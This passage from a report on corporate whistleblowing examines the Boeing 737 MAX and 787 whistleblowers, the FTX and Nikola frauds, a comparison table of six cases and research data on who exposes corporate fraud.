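Ewbank's proposal was related to the cause of the crashes, since a bad angle-of-attack reading had set off MCAS in both, but he acknowledged that nobody could be certain synthetic airspeed would have prevented them. His complaint came too late to prevent either crash. He also wrote that employees' fear of retaliation was high, which is evidence about the atmosphere at Boeing rather than any particular harm to him. Boeing replied that it considered such complaints thoroughly and protected the confidentiality of those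 who made them.

### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, to say that schedule pressure was damaging quality. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft.

Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would temporarily stop production if it had safety problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired workers to help. Pierson retired that August, and the Lion Air aircraft crashed in October.

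Pierson then wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2018 and to the board in February 2019, a few weeks before the second crash. Boeing did not stop the production line. His letter to the board is the closest example here to a direct test of internal reporting. No controlling shareholder could have prevented the directors from acting, but the warning had no visible effect. Pierson later took his concerns to federal agencies and testified before the House committee in December 2019. His case is mainly about managers ignoring a warning, since he had retired and did not claim that Boeing had dismissed him.

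Boeing answered that no authority investigating the crashes had found that factory conditions contributed to them. That was fair for the Lion Air crash, where the faulty sensor was a used part that a Florida workshop had rebuilt and a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before. The Ethiopian case is less clear. In their final report in 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor's failure on electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed and thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Either way, the software acted on a single sensor, and Pierson had not warned about that design.

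### John Barnett and the aviation whistleblower law

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, later as a quality manager at the 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He complained to his supervisors first, and went to journalists after retiring in 2017. He described clusters of metal slivers hanging over the flight control wiring, according to BusinessWorld's *Boeing whistleblower who raised safety concerns found dead* (2024). He also said workers under pressure had fitted substandard parts. Newsday's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death* reported that he was also concerned about faults in up to a quarter of the 787's oxygen systems.

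All of this concerned a different aircraft from the MAX, built in a different factory. A 2017 FAA review supported part of his account, finding that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. The agency ordered Boeing to fix the problem.

Barnett alleged that Boeing had retaliated against him while he worked there. MEAWW's *What happened to Boeing whistleblower John Barnett?* described recordings of his testimony used in a 2026 documentary. In the recordings, he said that several managers had berated him, and that Boeing had lowered his performance rating and docked his pay after he put his concerns in writing. Boeing said that some allegations in the documentary were unfounded and that it had dealt with others or was still working on them.

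His claim fell under a 2000 law known as AIR21, which protects aviation workers who report suspected safety violations to their employer or the federal government. Congress amended it in 2020 to explicitly cover aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Employees have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department and must show that the report contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer can win if it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and compensation.

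Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, AIR21 does not let an employee go to federal court when the Labor Department is slow. A complainant who disagrees with the department's investigators can take the case to one of its administrative judges, and federal courts hear it only on appeal. Barnett's lawyers had been pursuing his case since 2017, according to Fortune (2025), and seven years later he was still giving pretrial testimony. A company the size of Boeing can withstand such a delay much more easily than one retired employee.

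Barnett died on 9 March 2024, partway through his deposition, and the authorities ruled his death a suicide. His estate continued the retaliation case. In March 2025 the family also sued Boeing for wrongful death, arguing that its conduct had caused his post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. David Boies, whose firm had represented Theranos, joined the family's lawyers.

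Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000 to settle the wrongful-death suit, including $20,000 for legal costs. It denied contributing to his death and said it had already reviewed his concerns, according to AVweb's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the two sides also reached a "full, final and confidential settlement", so $50,000 may not be the whole amount. The case ended without a trial on whether Boeing had retaliated.

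### Sam Salehpour's Senate testimony

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, testified in April 2024 before the Senate subcommittee that had investigated Enron's directors two decades earlier. Boeing assembles the 787's fuselage from large sections, and workers must fill any gap between them wider than a few thousandths of an inch. Salehpour said workers had forced sections together to make gaps seem smaller and left some unfilled, which could weaken the fuselage over many years of flying. He also described workers jumping on parts of the larger 777 to make them line up.

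He raised the matter with his managers before complaining to the FAA in January 2024. He testified that his managers had told him to keep quiet, excluded him from meetings, moved him from the 787 to the 777 and threatened him physically. Boeing said that it prohibited retaliation and that his claims about the 787 were inaccurate. Boeing said it had put a test fuselage through 165,000 simulated flights without finding signs of fatigue.

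That test is relevant evidence, but it fully addresses Salehpour's warning only if the test fuselage had gaps like those he described. Boeing had also halted most 787 deliveries for much of 2021 and 2022 while it dealt with gaps and other manufacturing defects, so gaps were a known problem on the plane. Salehpour warned of possible future damage, and neither the MAX crashes nor the door-plug accident shows whether he was right.

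### Joshua Dean at Spirit AeroSystems

Boeing bought the MAX's fuselages from Spirit AeroSystems in Wichita, Kansas, where Joshua Dean was a quality auditor. In October 2022 he told managers that workers had incorrectly drilled holes in the rear pressure bulkhead, a dome that helps keep the cabin pressurised. He said the managers did nothing.

Spirit fired him in April 2023 for missing a different defect, in the fittings that attach the tail fin. Dean said the company had made him a scapegoat. An outsider can't easily tell whether the missed defect or his earlier report was the real reason. He complained to the FAA and the Labor Department, and gave evidence in a lawsuit by Spirit's shareholders.

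Dean said he had reported the misdrilled holes about ten months before Boeing publicly acknowledged them in August 2023. Boeing said they posed no immediate danger to aircraft in service. Spirit disputed the shareholders' allegations and said it encouraged employees to raise concerns. Dean was right about the holes, which were unrelated to MCAS or to the panel that came off a MAX in January 2024. He died after a short illness in April 2024, and no official finding has connected his death with his reports.

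### The panel that came off in flight

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, an almost new MAX, six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. All 177 people on board survived, eight with minor injuries.

Workers at Renton had opened the plug during assembly and closed it again without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Investigators said even one bolt could have prevented the accident (Michigan Public, 2025), but they never found out who had closed the plug. Boeing's rules allowed only specialist technicians to do this job, and none of them was at work at the time. Nobody made the record that would have prompted an inspection, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. The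 NTSB therefore named Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its workers as the probable cause. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

Pierson had described rushed work and poor quality in the same factory five and a half years earlier. None of the insiders discussed here had warned about this plug, and an inspector could not have known from Pierson's email to look for missing bolts. But he had described conditions in which such a mistake was more likely, and Boeing could have acted on his warning without knowing which part would fail.

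### How much the accidents changed

After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing revised the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months.

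The House investigation also began within days of the second crash. Whistleblowers gave it documents, including the survey about undue pressure, and the committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others. The whistleblowers helped explain why the aircraft had been certified, but they had not stopped it from flying.

Boeing's directors replaced Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors over their oversight of safety. Taking the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, she described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way to receive safety complaints from employees. Enron's employees had also lacked a regular route to the board. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million.

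The FAA acted faster after the door-plug accident than it had on complaints from employees. Within about two months, it had given Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing what it called "systemic" quality problems, and the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation. Salehpour had been complaining internally for several years when he testified to the Senate that April. The accident made his claims more newsworthy but no more likely to be true.

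The second crash was decisive in stopping the MAX, and the door-plug accident in bringing closer supervision of the factory, because Boeing could dismiss an employee's warning as mistaken but could not deny an accident. Of the earlier warnings, the MCAS questions of 2015 and 2016 had the best chance of prompting action before a crash. If a representative had taken them to the FAA together with the simulator result, the agency would have had specific grounds to demand a second sensor or better training before anyone died. Pierson's warning would have been harder to act on because it named no single defect, and acting on Barnett's would not have fixed the MAX.

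### The criminal case after the crashes

The Justice Department charged Boeing only over what two of its technical pilots had told the FAA about MCAS, not over the warnings the company had ignored. The pilots' statements affected what the agency required in manuals and training. One of the pilots, Mark Forkner, had told a colleague in 2016 that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

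| Date | Step in the case against Boeing |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The department charges Boeing but defers prosecution for three years |
| 5 January 2024 | The door plug blows out, two days before the agreement expires |
| May 2024 | The department finds that Boeing broke the agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea deal |
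| May 2025 | The department reaches a new deal and asks to drop the charge |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the case |
| March 2026 | A federal appeals court refuses to revive it |
| May 2026 | The appeals court refuses to rehear the families' appeals |

*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) sets out the January 2024 dates. Its author, Paul Cassell, represents many of the victims' families, but the dates are not in dispute. If the door plug had held for a few more days, prosecutors would have had much less reason to reopen a case they had been about to close.

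The 2025 deal required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including a fine, compensation for families and spending on safety, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company, which would then face no further punishment. Forkner's acquittal made that risk more plausible. According to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, O'Connor called the families' objections compelling but concluded that he could not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagreed about the public interest. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the deal.

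The families had argued that prosecutors failed to consult them properly. The appeals court rejected this argument in March 2026 and declined to reconsider in May, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Shareholders had less success suing over the door plug accident than over the crashes. A Delaware court dismissed their suit against current and former directors and officers over the safety and manufacturing problems that preceded the accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

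## FTX and Nikola: two further founder-led frauds

Theranos had a controlling founder, but Wirecard, Enron and Boeing did not, so any conclusion about the effect of voting control rests on one company. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, is a second example because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, owned most of it. Nikola, an American maker of electric trucks, had a dominant founder without majority control, and people who knew his claims were false took their evidence to a short seller. Both companies, like the first four, are famous because someone exposed them, so the comparison still leaves out companies whose wrongdoing stayed hidden.

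### Who controlled FTX

Customers deposited dollars and cryptocurrencies with FTX to trade. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, used the exchange on special terms. John Ray, an insolvency specialist who had worked on Enron's bankruptcy, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive of FTX on 11 November 2022. *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) put Bankman-Fried's stake at about 75% of the company behind the international exchange, 53% of the company behind the American one and 90% of Alameda. Apart from the co-founders, no investor held more than 2% of any part of the group.

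Bankman-Fried's stakes were so large that he did not need the 100-vote shares that Theranos created for Holmes. He also had little to fear from directors. Fortune (2022) reported from Ray's filing that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. A worried employee at Theranos could at least write to a director, even if it did little good.

An exchange normally protects itself by selling a customer's holdings when the customer's balance falls below zero. FTX's code exempted Alameda from this rule and let it run a negative balance of up to $65 billion, according to *FTX employees found Alameda’s secret backdoor months before collapse*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business. Suppose customers deposit $100 million and Alameda, which has deposited nothing, withdraws $40 million. The customers' screens still show $100 million, but the exchange has only $60 million,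 and nobody outside notices until customers ask for more than that.

### The team that found Alameda's privileges

In spring 2022, employees of LedgerX, a small American exchange that FTX had bought, were checking whether they could use the code from FTX's international exchange in the United States. On 5 May one of them wrote that a few parts of the code gave Alameda special treatment. LedgerX's chief risk officer, who led the team, replied that the international exchange had looser rules but "we should clean up this sort of stuff".

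She told the head of LedgerX, who discussed the exemption with Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering. Singh removed a section of code, and the head of LedgerX believed this had solved the problem. Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud, and prosecutors said he had helped program Alameda's privileges. As at Wirecard, a referral that looked sensible took the complaint to someone involved in the wrongdoing. The apparent repair may also have contained the complaint better than a refusal would have, because staff who think a fault is gone have no reason to call a regulator.

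The chief risk officer lost her job that August, after FTX executives circulated what they said were screenshots of inappropriate messages she had sent to colleagues. Some of the Journal's sources said the messages were doctored or taken out of context, and that she had irritated her bosses by finding problems. The evidence for retaliation is disputed. She and the company had agreed on a $5 million settlement but had not completed the paperwork when FTX collapsed.

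LedgerX's later owner said an internal investigation had found no evidence that any employee knew of code that let Alameda take customers' money. Both this and the Journal's account could be true, because someone could know that Alameda was exempt from a rule without knowing that it was spending customers' deposits. Can Sun, the general counsel of FTX's international business, testified that he learned of the exemption in August or September 2022, but did not learn until 7 November that it let Alameda withdraw customers' funds.

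### Paying people who complained

The fullest account of how FTX handled complaints is the bankruptcy examiner's report, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), which drew on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. FTX kept no record of complaints, so the firm had to identify them from severance agreements. It found settlements totalling more than $25 million with seven people who had alleged wrongdoing, and concluded that FTX's own lawyers had not properly investigated their allegations.

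A former employee of FTX's American exchange alleged market manipulation and insider trading. The employee had worked there for less than two months, on a salary of $200,000 a year, and received $1.8 million. FTX then hired the employee's lawyers for five years at more than $200,000 a month, which would have totaled over $12 million. By the time FTX went bankrupt, the lawyers had produced only a three-page memorandum written by a non-lawyer.

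A lawyer at Alameda objected that the company was handling customers' money without the necessary licence. Daniel Friedberg, Alameda's general counsel, dismissed the lawyer, who had been in the job for less than three months and received $2 million. FTX also dismissed an employee it had hired three months earlier to work on its money-laundering controls. The employee had criticised those controls, and FTX paid the employee about three times their annual salary.

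An executive at the American exchange wrote to Bankman-Fried, Singh and Friedberg that the group was misleading regulators and investors. Friedberg told him he should not have written the letter and suggested he apologise to Bankman-Fried. The executive resigned in September 2022 and agreed to a settlement worth more than $16 million, according to Cleary, who did not name him. In response to the examiner's findings, Brett Harrison, who resigned as the American exchange's president that month, denied receiving $16 million or signing any settlement, CryptoPotato reported.

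Companies also settle weak complaints, and large payments do not prove that FTX was buying silence. Two law firms later concluded that FTX had dismissed one of the complainants for inappropriate conduct. Six departing employees with no known complaint also received large payments, ranging from $885,000 to nearly $12 million. But about 73% of the agreements with departing staff who had not complained were for less than $100,000. An honest company would also normally investigate an allegation before paying $1.8 million to settle it. Some details come from a lawsuit that FTX's new managers brought against Friedberg, which was still pending when Cleary reported.

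Alameda may have been doing this for years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* wrote that most people directly involved in Alameda's early period had signed non-disclosure agreements in return for severance pay. This is hearsay, although it fits what Quinn Emanuel later found.

Theranos used lawyers' letters to frighten its former employees, but one kept talking to a reporter. A settlement may silence people more effectively, since someone who accepts one has less of a grievance and something to lose by speaking. A functioning board might have asked why the company was paying someone nine years' salary for less than two months' work.

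### A leaked balance sheet and a run on the exchange

Ian Allison's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur*, published by CoinDesk on 2 November 2022, described a private Alameda balance sheet. Alameda had listed assets of $14.6 billion at the end of June. About $5.8 billion of that was FTT, a token FTX had created that gave holders discounts on trading fees. By FTX's own figures, all the FTT in circulation was worth only $5.1 billion, so Alameda could not have sold its holding for anything like the stated value.

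Allison did not accuse anyone of taking customers' money, and he wrote that holding the tokens was not wrong in itself. But readers could see that Alameda's wealth depended on FTX. After the article, Changpeng Zhao, the head of rival exchange Binance, announced that it would sell its FTT, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Speculation emerges around Alameda Research and FTX solvency; Binance liquidates holdings*. The law firm Mayer Brown dated the announcement to 6 November. Two days later FTX agreed to sell itself to Binance, which withdrew from the deal on 9 November.

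Customers were meanwhile trying to withdraw their money, and FTX stopped paying them. Bloomberg reported that Bankman-Fried had told investors FTX was up to $8 billion short. Christina Rolle, head of the Bahamian securities regulator, submitted the story to a court in *Affidavit of Christina R. Rolle* (Rolle, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nine days after CoinDesk's article. Wirecard had answered its critics for years with denials and audited accounts, but FTX could not meet withdrawal requests that way.

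CoinDesk's article was probably the decisive step, because it gave Binance a reason to sell and customers a reason to worry. There is also a good case for Binance's announcement, because customers had already had four days to read about the balance sheet, and a large rival's decision to sell was a much stronger warning. CoinDesk did not name its source, so nobody can tell from the article whether the source was a whistleblower.

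Insiders' evidence mattered in court. As FTX was failing, Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, told her staff that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to repay loans. Fortune (2023) reported that an employee who had started three days earlier secretly recorded her, and that another, Christian Drappi, later gave prosecutors a copy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The court put customers' losses at about $8 billion.

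### Nikola's truck on a hill

Trevor Milton founded Nikola and was its executive chairman when it went public in June 2020 by merging with a listed shell company. Nikola was soon worth about $20 billion, with almost no revenue. Milton was the largest shareholder but did not own a majority, and his influence came largely from his reputation. Nikola told investors he was the source of "many, if not most" of its ideas. Milton said he had let the chief executive and finance chief handle an earnings call so that they would feel they had a voice.

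In December 2016 Milton presented a truck called the Nikola One as fully functioning, although it had no gears or motor cores in its axles and a cable under the stage powered the screens in the cab. In January 2018 Nikola published a video in which the truck appeared to drive along a level road. Nikola's staff had towed it to the top of a hill and let it roll down.

Paul Lackey, an engineer at a Nikola contractor, thought the video looked wrong and found out how Nikola had made it. He anonymously posted evidence online and gave information to Hindenburg Research, a firm that published investigations of companies whose shares it was selling short. Former employees and business partners also helped Hindenburg, which obtained emails, text messages and recorded conversations.

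Some managers inside Nikola were also worried. Elizabeth Fretheim, then its head of business development, testified that Milton's claims about hydrogen in a July 2020 podcast made her feel sick, because investors might rely on them. She did not want to contradict the executive chairman in front of customers. Her reluctance shows how a leader's standing can silence a senior manager without any threat.

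Bloomberg had reported in June 2020 that the truck Nikola showed in 2016 was incomplete. Milton vowed to sue and said everyone at the event had known this. General Motors still announced a partnership with Nikola on 8 September. Within days, Hindenburg Research published a much longer investigation, which called the company an "intricate fraud". An investigator had visited the road in the video and let an SUV roll down it in neutral. The SUV reached 56 miles an hour and travelled about two miles.

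### Nikola's denials and Milton's pardon

Nikola first issued a general denial without evidence against the specific claims, according to *Nikola shares slump after blanket denial of short-seller report* (Nicola and Welch, 2020). A few days later, it published a fuller reply accusing the short seller Hindenburg Research of distorting the facts, as reported in *Nikola releases fuller denial of short seller Hindenburg’s allegations* (Ludlow, 2020). Hindenburg argued in *We View Nikola’s Response As a Tacit Admission of Securities Fraud* that Nikola had now admitted the truck was not fully functioning, which contradicted what Milton had said on stage.

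The SEC and the Justice Department opened investigations, and Milton resigned that month. Shareholders later alleged, in Cohen Milstein's *Second Amended Complaint* (2023), that the board failed to oversee him and then gave him a generous separation agreement. Fortune (2021) reported that Nikola agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, which was to go into a fund for investors. A jury convicted Milton of securities fraud and wire fraud in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before he began serving his sentence.

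Hindenburg's report was decisive because it prompted the investigations. Nikola delivered its first two battery-powered trucks in December 2021, so without the report, it might have had real vehicles to show before anyone proved that the first one it had shown was a fake.

### Why an insider might choose a short seller

A short seller can spend more on an investigation than most newspapers because it profits directly from the result. Nikola's shares fell by about 24% in the two days after Hindenburg published its report, so a $10 million short position would have gained about $2.4 million before costs. A newspaper with the same story might gain readers and prizes, but it might also face a threat of legal action.

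Short sellers can also pay their sources, which newspapers generally refuse to do. Lackey received $600,000 from Hindenburg's profits, but the payment gave Milton's lawyer grounds to challenge him. Bloomberg's *Nikola Whistle-Blower Made $600,000 Off Short Sale, Jury Told* (2022) recounts that the lawyer pressed Lackey on his earlier statement that he was not using his knowledge to make money. Lackey said making money had not been his aim. He had also joined a complaint to the SEC that could earn him an award.

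As at Wirecard, the suspicion was reasonable but had no bearing on whether the claims were true. Hindenburg benefited from evidence that others could check without trusting it, such as Milton's recorded words and a hill in Utah. Wirecard's early short sellers lacked inside documents. Combining a short seller's money with insiders' documents seems to work better than either alone.

This route works only if the company's shares trade. Milton's claim about the truck was more than three years old when Nikola went public, and Hindenburg published about three months later. Theranos and FTX never listed their shares. A short seller would also have little use for evidence of a danger that did not threaten the share price.

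### The six cases side by side

A question mark in the table means the entry is disputed, estimated or a matter of judgement. The months run from the first internal report to public exposure, except at Boeing, where they run to the grounding of the MAX.

| Case | First internal report | Response | External recipient | Retaliation | Months | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | 2006, finance chief; April 2014, Tyler Shultz | Holmes fired the finance chief; Balwani belittled Shultz | New York State, the Journal, CMS | Dismissal, legal threats, surveillance (?) | About 9 years from 2006 (?); 18 from Shultz's email | CMS inspection for the tests; the Journal for public exposure |
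| Wirecard | Early 2018 (?), two employees to Gill | Marsalek took over the investigation | The FT | Forced resignation, bad references (?) | About 12 to the first article (?); about 28 to the collapse (?) | The FT's article of October 2019 (?) |
| Enron | Early 2000, McMahon (?); August 2001, Watkins | Transfer for McMahon; narrow legal review for Watkins | None before the collapse | McMahon's transfer (?); Fastow wanted to fire Watkins | About 20 from McMahon (?); 2 from Watkins | The Journal's reports of October 2001 (?) |
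| Boeing | December 2015, question about a single sensor (?) | Colleagues discounted the concern | None before the crashes; later the FAA and Congress | None known against these engineers; others alleged it | 39 | Second crash |
| FTX | May 2022, LedgerX team (?) | Singh removed some code | None known; CoinDesk's source is unknown | Dismissal (?) | 6 (?) | CoinDesk's article (?) |
| Nikola | None established (?) | Not applicable | Hindenburg, the SEC | None known against Lackey | Not known | Hindenburg's publication |

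The number of months is a poor measure of how quickly companies respond. Investigators with subpoenas searched Enron's and Boeing's files for early warnings, and a less thorough search would have missed the earliest ones and made the delays look shorter. At FTX, many of the complaints Cleary described have no published date, so the real delay may be much longer than six months.

The table also cannot show how often internal reports fail, because it leaves out companies that acted on a warning and frauds that nobody discovered. Six cases cannot isolate the effect of voting control either. Internal warnings failed at Enron and Boeing, which had no controlling founder, so voting control is not necessary for failure. Theranos and FTX had controlling founders, but they were also private companies, which alone would have made their frauds harder for outsiders to find.

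## Data on who brings corporate fraud to light

Researchers have studied who exposed corporate fraud in hundreds or thousands of cases, most far less famous than Theranos or Enron. The best-known of these studies, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), covers every reported fraud at a large American company between 1996 and 2004.

### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 alleged frauds

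The three finance professors started with securities class actions, in which shareholders jointly sue a company for misleading them. American law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so a large fraud that comes to light will probably lead to one. But many of the suits are weak.

Dyck and colleagues therefore narrowed the 2,171 suits to the 501 that concerned American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits settled for less than $3 million, and some special types, such as those over how investment banks had shared out new stock. That left 230. They removed another 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made the optimistic statements at issue, and had probably settled to avoid publicity.

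The remaining 216 are alleged frauds. The companies almost always settled without admitting anything, so no court decided whether their executives meant to deceive anyone. Of the six companies discussed so far, only Enron's fraud is in the sample. Wirecard was German, Theranos and FTX had no listed shares, and the Boeing and Nikola cases came later.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles and looked for whoever had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. A research assistant and at least one of the professors classified each case separately, and the professors repeated the classification a year later. They also checked share prices, which fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the date they had chosen, so investors were evidently learning something important then.

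In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by settlements and fines | Share in the 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% | 19% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% | |
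| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% | |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% | 14% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% | 7.6% | |

The last column comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), an earlier version of the published article with the same title. The other columns and the discussion below use the published article's figures as given in its October 2009 manuscript. The earlier version had 230 cases, according to NBER's summary for general readers, also titled *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007). The later version also had 230 cases before its last filter, so that filter may explain some of the difference between the two versions' figures.

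Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but fewer than one in five. The SEC, whose job is to police securities fraud, exposed about one in fifteen. Employees and industry regulators often come across wrongdoing in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to look for it among thousands of companies.

Journalists exposed 13% of the cases, but their share rose to almost a quarter when the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines. A reporter gains more from exposing a famous company than an obscure one. The Wall Street Journal or the New York Times was first to report 10 of the 11 cases that daily newspapers exposed. An insider at a little-known company may have trouble finding an interested newspaper that has the money and lawyers to publish the story.

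The figure for short sellers is the least reliable. Only five had openly exposed a fraud. The researchers credited short sellers with 17 more cases because bets against the company's shares were unusually high in the three months before the fraud came out. But a trader who hears a rumour can bet on it without exposing anything. This adjustment took no cases away from employees.

### When a journalist publishes what employees supplied

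John Carreyrou published the Theranos story, but former employees had supplied much of the evidence. Dyck and colleagues credited the media with exposing a fraud only if the article did not attribute its information to anyone else, including an unnamed employee. By that rule, they would probably have credited employees with exposing Theranos, because the Journal's first article reported employees' doubts about the machine.

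The rule does not work when the source stays hidden. CoinDesk described Alameda's private balance sheet without saying who had provided it, so a researcher applying the rule would have credited the media. Dyck and colleagues acknowledged that an employee might have secretly tipped off the person they credited, and that their count of employees could therefore be too low. The true number is unknown, but if employees had secretly supplied the evidence in half of the media and short-seller cases, their total would rise from 26 to 47, or from 17% to 31%.

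Another difficulty is that the first person to raise doubts publicly may not be the one whose action was needed to stop the fraud. In Enron's case, the researchers credited Jonathan Weil's article of September 2000, not Sherron Watkins. They were right to leave out Watkins, because her letter was still private when Enron collapsed, but Enron carried on for more than a year after Weil's article.

Naming one detector per case also hides how insiders, journalists and officials share the work of exposing a fraud, as they did at Theranos. A data set that recorded each contribution separately would be more useful for judging how much whistleblowers contribute, but much harder to compile. The 17% is best understood as the share of frauds in which an employee was visibly the first to come forward. Insiders' evidence was probably necessary in a larger share.

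In another respect, the 17% overstates how often junior staff expose their leaders, because the researchers counted anyone who worked for the company as an employee. They included several finance executives, a chief executive who had just taken over at the telecoms company ICG, and a union that exposed the problem at the Union Pacific railway. They also included Weston Smith of HealthSouth, a hospital company, who received a 27-month sentence. Smith, like about a third of the named employees, seems to have come forward partly to limit his legal liability.

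Most employees who came forward had little to gain. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 37% of the employee cases. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. These are the employees' own accounts, and some of the employees may have had other disputes with the company. The sample also leaves out everyone who considered the likely consequences and said nothing.

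### Healthcare companies and whistleblower awards

Some employees did have a financial reason to speak. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Three such cases in the sample had already settled, and the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees in that industry are more likely to have a claim. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds, or 41%, compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries, or 14%. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

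Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its awards, so the researchers tested two other explanations for the healthcare result. Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing in general, but regulation itself made no detectable difference. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives were doing. Employees did expose more frauds in industries with flatter hierarchies, but this did not explain the healthcare result.

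The comparison still depends on seven cases. If employees had exposed four healthcare frauds instead of seven, their share would have been 24%. Awards cannot explain all seven cases, because Smith filed no False Claims Act suit, and the doctors who exposed PhyCor, a company that managed medical practices, seem to have wanted better working conditions.

The professors also asked whether large awards encourage baseless claims. Their filters removed 13 of 30 healthcare suits (43%) and 272 of 471 suits in other industries (58%), so healthcare suits were, if anything, less likely to be weak. This is reassuring about shareholders' lawsuits but much weaker evidence about employees' claims, because a shareholder who sues over a fallen share price is not seeking a whistleblower award. Studies designed to test whether awards and legal protection change what employees do provide better evidence.

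### Estimating the frauds nobody caught

The same three professors found a way to estimate how many frauds stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. After Enron failed, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing the next scandal, and journalists and short sellers were looking for one.

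Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 similar companies. Ordinary scrutiny of the first group brings 30 frauds to light, and much heavier scrutiny of the second brings 90 to light. If fraud was equally common in both groups to begin with, the first group must also contain at least 90 frauds, so ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of them.

It is "at most" because even heavy scrutiny may miss some frauds. If it found only three quarters of them, the 90 it exposed would come from a total of 120, and ordinary scrutiny would have caught 30 of 120, or a quarter. In general:

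share caught normally = (30 ÷ 90) × share caught under heavy scrutiny

The other assumption could lead to an error in the opposite direction. If the heavily scrutinised companies were 50% more likely to commit fraud, their 90 frauds would correspond to 60 in the ordinary group, and ordinary scrutiny would have caught half of them. So the argument depends heavily on whether Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, which is a natural suspicion because Andersen is best known for auditing Enron.

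*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, before the scandal. The measures included frauds that later came to light and statistical warning signs in the accounts. Andersen's clients had more debt and worked in somewhat different industries, but the paper did not find them significantly more likely to commit fraud on any measure. It also found no significant difference between the groups when it repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The second test is especially useful because unusually dishonest companies should have kept producing more scandals.

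The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The researchers counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

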